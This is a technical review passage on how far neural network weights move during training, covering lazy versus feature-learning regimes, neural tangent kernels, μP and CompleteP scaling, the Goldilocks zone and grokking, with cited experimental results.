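Increasing α from 1 to 100 makes a curved problem almost linear, even though the model has only one weight in both cases.

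Width matters because the scale usually changes with it. Chizat and colleagues show that for a network that sums the outputs of n hidden units and multiplies the sum by a factor c, κ is at most of order 1/√n + 1/(cn). If c = 1/√n, both terms shrink as the network gets wider, and training becomes lazy. If c = 1/n, the second term stays at 1 at every width, and the hidden units can keep learning features. Larger initial weights have a similar effect to a larger α, as long as the initial output stays small. In a network of q ReLU layers without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^q.

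The scaling convention also affects the reported distance. In Amari's network, the output weights have length 1 and move by order 1/√n. In other theorems, every weight starts at a size of about 1 and the final sum is divided by √n. The weight vector then has length of order √n, and the distance it moves is bounded by a constant that does not depend on width. Relative to the initial length, the movement is of order 1/√n in both cases.

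### Convolutional networks did worse when lazy

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training could explain why neural networks work so well in practice. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network to imitate another network with three hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs. With c = 1/√n, its error on new inputs grew as it became wider, while with c = 1/n the error stayed close to zero.

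They then trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They subtracted the network's initial output so that it started at zero, and multiplied the result by values of α from 1 to 10 million. As α grew, accuracy fell substantially and then levelled off, while the share of hidden units that were active on the same images before and after training rose, a sign that the network was close to linear.

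A second experiment used wider networks, with 8 times the usual channels for VGG-11 and 7 times for ResNet-18, and compared ordinary training with training at α = 10 million.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18 | lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

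Two older methods, which use fixed features instead of learned ones, also did better than the lazy networks, reaching 82.3 and 84.2 percent accuracy on new images.

These lazy networks did not even fit their training images, so their results don't establish that lazy networks generalize badly. Chizat and colleagues trace the poor fit to poor conditioning, meaning that the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel differ greatly in size, so some errors shrink much more slowly than others. For VGG-11 and 500 images, the largest 0.2 percent of the eigenvalues were about ten times the next ones, and the rest fell off roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. If that pattern continued to the last of the 5000 eigenvalues, σ_max/σ_min would be about 70, and the bound of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi would allow gradient descent to move up to 280 times the distance to the nearest solution. Chizat and colleagues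 also mention a linearized convolutional network with a specially designed architecture, which avoided this problem and reached 77.4 percent, much better than 61.7 percent but still well short of the ordinary networks. The experiments are good evidence that successful convolutional networks don't train in the lazy regime, but weaker evidence about how well a lazy network could do at best.

### Where the lazy approximation holds

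*Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists what the standard derivation requires: independent random initial weights, hidden layers whose width goes to infinity, extra scaling factors, infinitely small learning steps, unlimited training time, and weights that stay close to their initial values. Practical training usually starts from independent random weights, but its widths, step sizes and training time are finite, and whether the weights stay close to their initial values is the question here.

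Proofs of lazy training require enormous widths. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a lazy-training theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and fixed biases, trained with squared loss. The hidden units start in identical pairs with opposite output weights, so the initial output is zero. The theorem requires between 2.5 and 5.4 quadrillion hidden units for 16 examples with 8 inputs each, depending on the examples, and between 10 and 55 quadrillion for 32 examples with 16 inputs each. At the widths for 16 examples, the weights of each hidden unit start at around 1 and move by less than 0.0001.

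These widths are sufficient, but much narrower networks may also be lazy. Most of the required width comes from limiting how far the kernel can drift, which takes a width that grows as the fourth power of the number of examples. For 16 examples, ensuring only that the initial kernel is close to its average takes a few hundred million units. The theorem gives no support for treating networks of practical size as lazy, and Zhu describes its practical reach as narrow.

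How far the weights move also depends on the loss. Classifiers, including language models, usually train with cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the right answer. If the labels give that answer a probability of exactly 1, no finite output reaches zero loss. Training keeps pushing the outputs apart, so the weights keep moving, as in the three-weight network, where z ended far below −1. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that in this case the tangent kernel does not converge to a fixed kernel during training as the width grows, whereas in regression it does.

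Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that either of two changes restores the lazy regime in wide networks. One is to add a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the initial weights, unlike ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The other is to smooth the labels, so that every class gets some probability. With ten classes and target probabilities of 0.91 for the right one and 0.01 for each of the others, the loss is lowest when the right class's output exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, so training can stop at finite outputs. With either change, the gap between the network and its linear approximation shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

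Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, may make lazy training harder to reach. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, studied a simplified version followed by a two-layer network. They calculate that this model would need a width above 10²⁴ on MNIST and 10²⁹ on CIFAR-10 to train lazily, because the attention step cubes the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the data. In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer network came closer to its predicted lazy limit as it got wider, but the version with attention did not do so consistently on MNIST and moved away from the limit on CIFAR-10. These results don't support a claim as broad as the title's. Unlike attention in a language model, the attention step they studied has no trainable weights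 and takes in the whole training set at once. The calculated widths also come from an upper bound on how far the kernel can deviate from its limit, so smaller widths might also be enough.

Researchers usually conclude that the activations of hidden units do not change at all in the infinite-width lazy limit, so the network learns no features. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, challenges this conclusion, along with the view that very deep lazy networks must give trivial outputs that ignore the data.

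The linear approximation has had more success in fine-tuning, where a trained model learns an additional task and the relevant distance is from the pretrained weights instead of a random draw. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They penalized the distance from the start with different strengths and measured the gap between the outputs of the model and its linear approximation. These are some of the results for judging whether film reviews are positive or negative:

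| Strength of penalty | Distance moved | Gap from the linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty kept the model closer to its linear approximation, and accuracy hardly fell except at the highest strength. The weakest penalty reduced the distance the weights moved by more than a third, but the gap between the model and its linear approximation grew. A shorter distance therefore does not always mean that training is closer to linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning was not close to linear.

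A kernel that changes during training can still be simple to analyse. In the fine-tuning runs described in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025), the tangent kernel of large language models changed, but its direction was very stable, meaning that its entries kept nearly the same proportions to one another. If only the overall size of the kernel changes, the errors follow the same course as with a fixed kernel, only faster or slower. Fine-tuning then mostly strengthens features the model already had.

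## How far does training move a network that learns features?

In the lazy regime, the weights of a wide network move very little and the activations of its hidden units barely change. When a network learns features, its activations change substantially, but its weights need not move far. In a hidden layer of width 4096, changing each weight by less than 2 percent of its typical size can change the activations by as much as their original size, if the change is in the right direction.

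### Why a short move can have a large effect

Suppose a unit in such a layer has incoming weights with variance 1/n, so their typical size is 1/64, and each of its inputs is 1 or −1. Its weighted sum has 4096 terms, each with a size of about 1/64 and a random sign. Most of them cancel, so the total is typically about √4096 × 1/64 = 1.

If every weight into the unit changes by 1/4096, up if its input is 1 and down if its input is −1, all the changes push the sum the same way, and it rises by 4096 × 1/4096 = 1. Each weight changes by only 1.6 percent of its typical size. With random signs, changes of the same size would move the sum by only about 1/64. Changing the weights of all 4096 units in this aligned way moves the whole matrix a distance of 1, compared with its initial length of 64.

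Gradient descent moves the weights in directions of this kind. For a single training example, the gradient for a weight is its input times the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's weighted sum. Every row of the update is therefore a multiple of the same input vector, so the update has rank one and is aligned with the activations that produced it.

### The spectral condition

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, derive a general condition from this alignment. They want each hidden layer's activations to have a typical size of order 1, so that the size neither grows nor shrinks with width, and to change by order 1 during training. They show that this happens if each weight matrix and each update has a spectral norm of order √(outputs/inputs), which is 1 for a square matrix. Norms of a larger order make training blow up as the width grows.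 Defining feature learning as an order-1 change in the activations is modest, but they point out that any other reasonable definition requires such a change.

A short Euclidean move can satisfy this condition. The spectral norm is the largest of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions), while the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all their squares. In an n by n random matrix, a large share of the n singular values are comparable to the largest, so if the spectral norm is of order 1, the Frobenius norm is of order √n. A rank-one update has only one nonzero singular value, so its two norms are equal. It can therefore match the weight matrix in spectral norm while its Frobenius norm is smaller by a factor of about √n.

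The update from a batch of examples averages many rank-one matrices, so it could have a much higher rank. Yang and colleagues measured the stable rank of the updates, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, in networks with hidden layers of width 300, using the CIFAR-10 photographs. The stable rank could have been as high as 300 but stayed below 10 even for large batches, so the Frobenius norm was at most about three times the spectral norm. The updates also stayed well aligned with the incoming activations.

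In one experiment, networks with two hidden layers of equal width, from 16 to 4096 units, were trained to tell airplanes from cars in 200 photographs. In the networks that met the spectral condition, the relative change in the activations over the whole of training was about the same at every width. The relative change in the hidden weight matrix was also about the same at every width in spectral norm, but it fell with width in Frobenius norm, so whether the weights of a wide network "don't move" depends on the norm. With the scaling used in neural tangent kernel theory, the relative changes in the activations and in the spectral norm of the hidden matrix both fell like 1/√n, where n is the width.

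### How the move compares with the thin shell

For an n by n hidden matrix whose weights start with variance 1/n, the theory gives the following sizes. The last column sets the unknown constants to 1.

| Quantity | Width n | Width 4096 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial length | √n | 64 |
| Spread of the initial length | 0.71/√n | 0.011 |
| Distance between two random draws | √(2n) | 90.5 |
| Distance moved in feature learning | order 1 | 1 |
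| The same, relative to the initial length | order 1/√n | 1.6% |
| Distance moved in the lazy regime | order 1/√n | 0.016 |
| The same, relative to the initial length | order 1/n | 0.024% |

If training moves the matrix a distance of 1 at right angles to its initial value, the matrix's length grows from 64 to √(64² + 1), or about 64.008. This increase of 0.008 is smaller than the spread of 0.011 in the lengths of random initial matrices, so the trained matrix is still in the thin shell, and its length alone would not distinguish it from a new random initial matrix.

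This comparison is the same at every width, because a perpendicular move of length d increases the matrix's length by about d²/(2√n), which is 0.71d² times the spread. But a move of length 3, which is also of order 1, puts the matrix more than six standard deviations above the typical length. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether a particular trained matrix has left the shell.

The direction of a move matters as well as its size, because a move of length 1 straight outwards would change the length by about 90 times the spread. Gradient descent mostly avoids such moves in wide networks. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling one weight matrix doubles the output, so the inner product of a matrix with its gradient equals the output times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, averaged over the training examples. This number is of order 1 at any width. With small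 steps and a learning rate that does not depend on width, the squared length of the hidden matrix therefore changes by order 1 over a fixed training time, and the length itself changes by order 1/√n, which is the same order as the spread.

These results hold the number of steps and the batch size fixed while the width goes to infinity. Real training may take more steps than the network has units per layer, and the steps can add up. If each step had length 1 and was perpendicular to all the others, 4096 of them would move the matrix a distance of 64, which is its initial length. Yang and colleagues trained their networks for 10,000 steps, more than any of the widths, and were surprised at how closely the results still followed the theory. Their task was tiny, though, and the calculation leaves out weight decay.

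### Input and output layers

The relative move of 1/√n applies only to hidden matrices whose inputs and outputs both grow with the width. The first layer of the airplane and car network has 3072 inputs at every width. Its matrix starts with a length of order √n and moves by order √(n/3072), so its relative move is about 1/√3072, or 1.8 percent, at any width. Once the width exceeds 3072, the first layer moves farther than the hidden matrix and increasingly determines how far the whole network moves.

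Under the spectral condition, the weights in a layer with a single output start with a length of order 1/√n and move a distance of the same order, so the layer can change completely. The same is true of the vectors that a language model assigns to its tokens (words or pieces of words). Each vector starts with a length of order √n, and training can move it about as far.

### The mean-field limit

A network with one hidden layer has no square hidden matrix, so the first layer's behaviour dominates, and learning features can require the weights to move far. Take again a network that multiplies the sum of its n units' outputs by a factor c, with every weight starting at a size of about 1. Chizat and colleagues and *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explain that whether this network becomes lazy as it gets wider depends on how c scales with n.

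If c = 1/√n, the network can change its output by 1 when each unit's contribution to the sum changes by 1/√n, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. If c = 1/n, each contribution has to change by about 1. The weight vector starts with a length of order √n. It moves by order 1 in the lazy case, c = 1/√n, but by order √n when c = 1/n, so in the second case the relative distance does not shrink as the network gets wider. This fits a bound in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (2020), which limits the relative distance to order (log n)/(cn). The bound goes to zero for c = 1/√n but not for c = 1/n.

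Letting n grow with c = 1/n gives the mean-field limit. The output is then an average over the units, so it depends only on the distribution of their weights, and for large n an integral over a density of weights can replace the average. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, compare the units to interacting particles in an external force field. Training moves each unit's weights by order 1, which changes the density.

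Adding units beyond a certain point makes little difference in this limit, because they only sample the same density more finely. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2019) extended the idea to deeper networks and argued that two networks of different widths can perform almost equally if both are wide enough. It illustrated this with four-layer networks of 100 to 1600 units per layer, trained on handwritten digits.

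### Where lazy training gives way to feature learning

Geiger and colleagues looked for the boundary between the two regimes. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 small images of clothes, split into two groups. Like Chizat and colleagues, they subtracted the network's initial output from its current output and multiplied the result by α. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude at several widths.

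The results depended on α√n, where n is the width (h in the paper). The rescaled test-error curves for different widths coincided when plotted against this number. At large values, the networks performed like ones with a tangent kernel frozen at its initial value, and their tangent kernel changed by a fraction of order 1/(α√n). Around α√n = 1, the kernel changed by about as much as its initial size, and below that the networks learned features. Widening a network without adjusting α therefore makes it lazier. For α = 0.1, the crossover comes at a width of around 100.

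Their explanation, which they present as heuristic, compares two times. With their choice of loss, lazy training finishes in a time of order 1. The units' weighted sums start at a size of about 1 and change at a rate of order 1/(α√n), so they take a time of order α√n to change substantially. If α√n is much larger than 1, training ends before this happens. If it is much smaller than 1, training is still running at that time, and both the weighted sums and the output weights have changed by order 1.

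By the time the activations have changed substantially, each weight in the hidden matrices has moved by only about 1/√n of its initial size. Yang and colleagues obtain the same relative change from the spectral condition.

When α is very small, the output at that time is still too small to fit the data. Geiger and colleagues suppose that the weights then keep growing in the same direction. In a network with L hidden layers, this multiplies the distance moved by about (α√n)^(−1/(L+1)). With three hidden layers and α√n = 0.0001, the factor is 10, so the relative move at a width of 10,000 would be about 10 percent instead of 1 percent. The distance therefore varies within the feature-learning regime, depending on α√n and the number of layers.

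Fully connected networks did better with lazy training than with feature learning on most of the image sets tested, including clothes, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. But a convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, which agrees with Chizat and colleagues' experiments. A fully connected network also did slightly better with feature learning on a compressed version of the digits that kept only ten numbers per image.

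### Maximal update parametrization in practice

Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced maximal update parametrization (μP) in 2021, a set of rules for how initial weights and learning rates should change with width. Yang and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the spectral condition. Engineers use it mainly to save money by tuning the learning rate on a small model. The same rate should also suit a large model if a step has the same effect on the activations at every width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues report in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) that many language models with published recipes use variants of μP, and that Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP that is probably similar.

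Most language models train with a version of Adam, an optimizer that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A step in an n by n matrix therefore has a length of about n times the learning rate. μP makes the learning rate for hidden matrices proportional to 1/n, which keeps the step length the same at every width. For example, a learning rate of 0.004 at width 128 becomes 0.00025 at width 2048.

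Kosson and colleagues tested the assumptions behind this rule by training LLaMA-style language models of different widths. The relative change in a layer's output equals the relative change in its weights times what they call the alignment ratio. At the start of training, this ratio is of order √n for width n, because the update is aligned with the activations and the random weights are not. At width 2048 the ratio is about 45, so changing the weights by about 0.02 percent changes the output by 1 percent.

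But the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width they compared. From then on, a step that changed the output by 1 percent also changed the weights by about 1 percent. They give two reasons:

- The batches contained about a million tokens, far more than the width of the network. An update that has to serve so many examples is less aligned with each of them. In a simplified model with unrelated examples, the combined effect of the other examples on a given output would be about 23 times that of the example itself at width 2048.
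- The weights become more aligned with the activations as updates accumulate and the random starting values matter less.

For most of training, weight decay kept the activations changing at a similar rate across widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also reports that μP mainly helps early in training. So for real language models, the distances in the table above are a better guide to the start of training than to its end.

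### Depth and newer optimizers

μP originally covered only changes in width. For depth, engineers also have to decide how much each block of a transformer should add to the residual stream. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared dividing each block's output by √L with dividing it by L, where L is the number of layers. They favour L and call the resulting method CompleteP.

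Their argument uses a block that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. Training changes the product by w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂ + Δw₁Δw₂. The linear approximation includes the first two terms but omits the third. Together, the L blocks should change the stream by order 1, so each should contribute order 1/L. If each block's output is divided by √L, each weight has to change by order 1/√L, and the third term is smaller than the others by a factor of √L. With 100 blocks, it is about a tenth as large, so each block becomes nearly lazy even though the stream still changes. If the output is divided by L instead, each weight changes by order 1 and all three terms are comparable.

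The choice between dividing by L and dividing by √L also affects how far the weights move. With division by L, each hidden matrix moves a distance that does not depend on depth, and the relative move for all of them together stays at order 1/√n. With division by √L, the relative move falls to order 1/√(Ln). For 100 layers of width 4096, the relative moves are about 1.6 and 0.16 percent, with the constants set to 1.

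In Dey and colleagues' experiments, a learning rate from a 2-layer model worked reliably in models of up to 128 layers only with CompleteP. With 1.5 billion non-embedding weights, CompleteP needed 11.8 percent less computation than μP at the best shape and 34.4 percent less with 179 layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule from spectral norms for any block with two or more transformations, including transformer blocks. If a block has only one transformation, division by √L is also compatible with the paper's condition.

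The recent move to the Muon optimizer undermines the short distances more directly. Developers have used Muon to train large language models in the Kimi, DeepSeek and Trinity series, according to *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026). Muon sets all the singular values of an update to the same size, which gives the update full numerical rank, as *Dion3* (2026) notes. An n by n update with spectral norm 1 then has length √n instead of about 1. At width 4096 its length is 64, the same as that of the initial matrix.

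The spectral condition still applies to Muon. *Extending μP* (2026) finds that Muon's learning rate needs no further adjustment for width if the update includes the factor √(outputs/inputs). Pot and colleagues find that dividing by L gives feature learning with Scion, a related optimizer. But the low-rank argument that the weights move only a short Euclidean distance no longer holds.

Zheng and colleagues describe a variant, used for models with up to a trillion weights, that multiplies the update by 0.2√n so that its typical size matches Adam's. At width 4096 and a learning rate of 0.001, each step has a spectral norm of 0.013 but a length of 0.82. Much of this movement may cancel between steps, so the final distance could be much shorter than the path. But a few steps in similar directions would move the matrix farther than the distance of about 1 that the table gives for feature learning.

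## Does the length of the initial weight vector affect learning?

Engineers set the radius of the thin shell when they choose the standard deviation of the initial weights. Multiplying every weight by 10 puts the starting point ten times as far from the origin in the same direction. This can change what the network learns, even in a ReLU network without biases, where it multiplies all the outputs by the same factor and so doesn't change which class the network assigns to any input before training.

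### The Goldilocks zone

In *The Goldilocks zone*, Fort and Scherlis (2019) looked for good starting distances from the origin by making training harder. They picked a random starting point at a chosen distance and let the optimizer move the weights in only a few random directions. In a second version, they also held the weights at their initial distance. The networks classified MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

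When the weights were kept at a fixed distance from the origin, training worked well only near the radius of Xavier initialization. Without that constraint, training also worked from smaller radii, but accuracy dropped sharply at larger ones. This is because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the line from the origin to the starting point, so moving either way along it takes the weights farther from the origin. Training can therefore move outwards to a better radius, but not inwards.

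Fort and Scherlis then measured the curvature of the loss at random points. Curvature is positive in directions where the loss bends upwards, as in a valley, and negative where it bends downwards, as on a hilltop. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular principal directions. They used two measures, both computed on low-dimensional surfaces because the full matrix is too large:

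- The fraction of eigenvalues that are positive.
- Tr(H)/‖H‖, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the square root of the sum of their squares.

The second measure, Tr(H)/‖H‖, compares the average curvature with its variation. Over random directions, the curvature has a mean of Tr(H)/N and a standard deviation of √2‖H‖/N. Suppose a network has a million weights and every eigenvalue of H is 1 or −1, with 50.3 percent of them positive. Then Tr(H) is 6000, ‖H‖ is 1000 and the ratio is 6. The mean curvature is 4.2 standard deviations above zero, so the loss curves downwards along only about one random direction in 90,000, even though it does so along almost half of the principal directions. Fort and Scherlis found a ratio of about 6 at the Xavier radius.

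Both measures were high only in a thick spherical shell called the Goldilocks zone. The much thinner shell of standard random draws lies within this zone, near the radius where the measures peak. The pattern held for fully connected networks of various widths and depths, but it was weaker with tanh units and looked different in convolutional networks.

The inner edge of the zone can be explained by how the loss changes with radius. Close to the origin, all the outputs are near zero, so a network with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, and the loss stays near ln 10, or 2.3. Farther out, the outputs of a network with L layers grow like the Lth power of the radius. The untrained network becomes confident in wrong answers, and its average loss grows at the same rate. The hills and valleys of the loss cancel when averaged over a sphere, but a line tangent to the sphere leads outwards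 in both directions, towards higher loss, which adds some positive curvature at every point. At the outer edge, ‖H‖ rises because the loss begins to vary more sharply across the sphere. Fort and Scherlis do not explain this sharper variation.

When the researchers started networks closer to the origin than the zone's inner edge and trained all the weights, the networks moved outwards to the zone. The researchers conjectured that the zone contains an unusually high density of good starting points and good end points.

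### The same zone at any radius

*Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) showed that length alone does not define the zone. Classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which can first divide the outputs by a number called the temperature. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the outputs by α^L, and a temperature of α^L cancels this exactly. For example, if the weights of a five-layer network are doubled, a temperature of 32 cancels the change.

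Every eigenvalue of the Hessian then shrinks by a factor of α², which leaves both curvature measures unchanged. If the learning rate also grows by a factor of α², the rescaled network follows the same training path as the original, magnified by α. An initial weight vector of any length can therefore lie in the zone, and changing the temperature can move a standard initialization out of it.

Vysogorets and colleagues explain the zone by splitting the Hessian into two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and it has no negative eigenvalues. The other comes from the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights, and its positive and negative eigenvalues nearly balance. A point lies in the zone if the first part's largest eigenvalue is at least comparable in size to the second's. At a temperature of 1, large weights push the probabilities to almost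 exactly 0 or 1, so the first part vanishes. Very small weights shrink both parts, but the first shrinks faster.

They also found that the zone does not reliably predict whether a network will train. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 when they multiplied its initial weights by anything above 1.8, whatever the learning rate, although its zone extended from 1 to 18. The failed networks produced outputs of exactly zero for more and more images. A fully connected network, by contrast, could train from far outside the zone. When its initial weights were very small, they grew until they reached the zone, and the network then trained normally. When they were 1000 times the usual size, the network fitted its training images perfectly but reached only 75 percent accuracy on new ones, about ten points less than with the usual weights. Fort and Scherlis had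 restricted training to a few directions, so their results may not apply to ordinary training, where all the weights can move.

Whether a radius is good can also depend on the loss. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) trained a network with 480 weights to solve a simple differential equation. They compared two training objectives that have the same solution: the squared error in the equation, and the Deep Ritz objective, a physical energy that the solution minimizes. They held the length of the weight vector fixed during training and tried ten lengths.

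Training failed at small lengths with both objectives. The squared error gave its best results between about 10 and 30 and got steadily worse beyond that, while the Deep Ritz objective did about equally well at every tested length of 10 or more. These experiments measured the final loss, not the curvature, so they tested only whether training has a preferred radius. When Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard removed the constraint, short weight vectors grew to a length of about 10 with either objective, close to PyTorch's default for this network.

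### Long starts and delayed generalization

Starting with a longer weight vector can also delay generalization. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but begins to do well on new data only much later. Researchers first saw this in small networks learning modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay to the length of the weight vector. They trained the network to the lowest loss it could reach at each of many fixed lengths. The training loss was high for short vectors and close to zero for all longer ones. The loss on new data was lowest at a middle length, w_c, and rose on both sides. A network that starts at a greater length, w₀, can therefore fit its training data without generalizing. If weight decay then shrinks the vector at a rate γ, the length reaches w_c after time ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so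 halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

Enlarging the initial weights produced grokking in tasks where it doesn't normally occur. With 1000 MNIST images and enlarged initial weights, a network fitted its training set quickly but improved on new images much later. With 1000 film reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its training data within about 100 steps and began to generalize after about 1000 steps. Standard initial weights gave no such delay on the reviews. Large training sets also reduced or removed the effect.

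Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a longer initial weight vector affects learning by making training lazier. Larger weights raise the scale of the network's output, and Chizat and colleagues showed that a larger output scale makes a network behave more like its linear approximation. The network first fits the data with its random initial features and learns better ones only later. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the same two phases mathematically, as fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift among solutions that fit the data.

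To separate length from laziness, Kumar and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with the same enlarged weights but multiplied the network's output by smaller and smaller constants. The delay gradually disappeared, although the initial length never changed. They did the same with a small transformer learning modular addition. In a two-layer network, doubling the initial weights had about the same effect as multiplying the output by four on the final test loss and on the distance the weights moved relative to their initial length. They also found grokking without weight decay in a network whose weight vector grew during training. Liu and colleagues' explanation does not cover this case.

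Laziness alone doesn't produce grokking, though. The initial features must also be poorly suited to the task, and the training set must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually but too small for it to do so at once. According to *Position* (2025), the delay in generalization depends on the scale of the initial weights relative to the targets, so larger targets can remove it just as smaller weights can.

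In 2025, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* still described the causal link between weight length and delayed generalization as unclear. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues tested that link directly on addition modulo 59. Networks trained normally began to generalize when their weight vectors had shrunk to a length of about 54.6. In other runs, Truong and colleagues let the network memorize its training data, then held the length at a chosen value.

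| Length held | Relative to 54.6 | Median steps until generalization |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every length, but the time they took to do so grew roughly exponentially with length, up to a relative length of about 1.25. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened this time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

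The initial length had no such effect. Networks that started with smaller weights drifted back to the usual length and generalized at the usual time. In other runs, Truong and colleagues set the length once during training to between 0.7 and 1.3 times 54.6, then let it change freely, and the time to generalize stayed within about 15 percent of normal. These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues because the initial length matters for as long as training preserves it. Truong and colleagues' standard weight decay removes 0.1 percent of the length at each step, so on its own it would undo a 30 percent excess in about 260 steps. Some of Liu and colleagues' MNIST runs started at nine times the usual length, with weight decay as low as a tenth of that strength. By the same calculation, that excess would last about 22,000 steps.

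The link between initial length and delayed learning is weaker in networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signal to a standard size. Doubling a matrix just before such a layer leaves the output unchanged, and Truong and colleagues found that the total length no longer controlled the delay. The length of the weights just before a normalization layer mainly affects how strongly each training step changes the network. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) shows that shrinking these weights raises the curvature of the loss. Halving them quadruples it, so a previously safe learning rate may become too high. Most language models contain normalization layers, so the delays in these small networks are a poor guide to how a longer initial weight vector would affect language models.

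### Equal lengths, different balance

Two initial weight vectors of equal length can also train in different regimes if that length is divided differently among their layers. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a single hidden unit, which has a vector of incoming weights, w, and one output weight, a. Suppose one unit starts with a = 2 and a w of length 0.5, while another starts with a = 0.5 and a w of length 2 in the same direction. Both units compute the same function, and both have a full weight vector of length √4.25, or about 2.06.

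The gradient for a unit's incoming weights w is proportional to its output weight a, and the gradient for a is proportional to the length of w. If a is large and w is short, the incoming weights learn quickly and can change which inputs activate the unit. If a is small and w is long, training mostly changes a, and the unit keeps responding to almost the same inputs. Under gradient descent with very small steps and one learning rate for all weights, a² − ‖w‖² stays constant, so training does not correct the imbalance.

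Kunin and colleagues trained a wide ReLU network to imitate a narrow one. When the initial weights were small overall but relatively large in the output layer, the hidden units turned to match those of the narrow network, and the error on new inputs was lowest. When the output weights were relatively small, the hidden units did not align. The weights moved only a short distance in the networks that learned features fastest, but they had to move far to fit the data in networks that started with a small overall scale and relatively small output weights.

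The balance matters in transformers too. Kunin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and found that it generalized much sooner when they scaled down only the initial embedding weights, which are less than 6 percent of the total. This also shortens the whole weight vector slightly, so the comparison isolates the effect of balance less cleanly than the single-unit one.

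Standard initialization recipes fix the typical length of each weight matrix, and therefore the balance between layers. Two runs that use the same recipe but different random seeds start from weight vectors that differ mostly in direction. Their lengths differ far too little to explain why the runs end up with different networks.

Changing how a network's weights are initialized can affect which solution training finds, even when it doesn't change the probability of drawing each classifier at random. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by 1000 changes none of its classifications, so each classifier is as probable after the change as before. This is also true among only the draws that classify every training example correctly. Yet in Vysogorets and colleagues' experiment, gradient descent reached about 85 percent accuracy on new images when the initial weight vector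 had its usual length, and 75 percent when it was 1000 times as long. If both networks fitted their training data equally well, gradient descent cannot have found classifiers with the same probabilities as those random draws at both lengths.

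## How far have trained networks been measured to move?

Theory predicts how the distance that weights move during training changes with network width, but it doesn't give the constants. Researchers measure the actual distance by saving the initial weights, training the network and comparing the two weight vectors. Most of these measurements are on small image classifiers. Other experiments replace some of the trained weights with initial, newly sampled or shuffled ones, which helps show which parts of the movement matter.

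### Distance, width and training data

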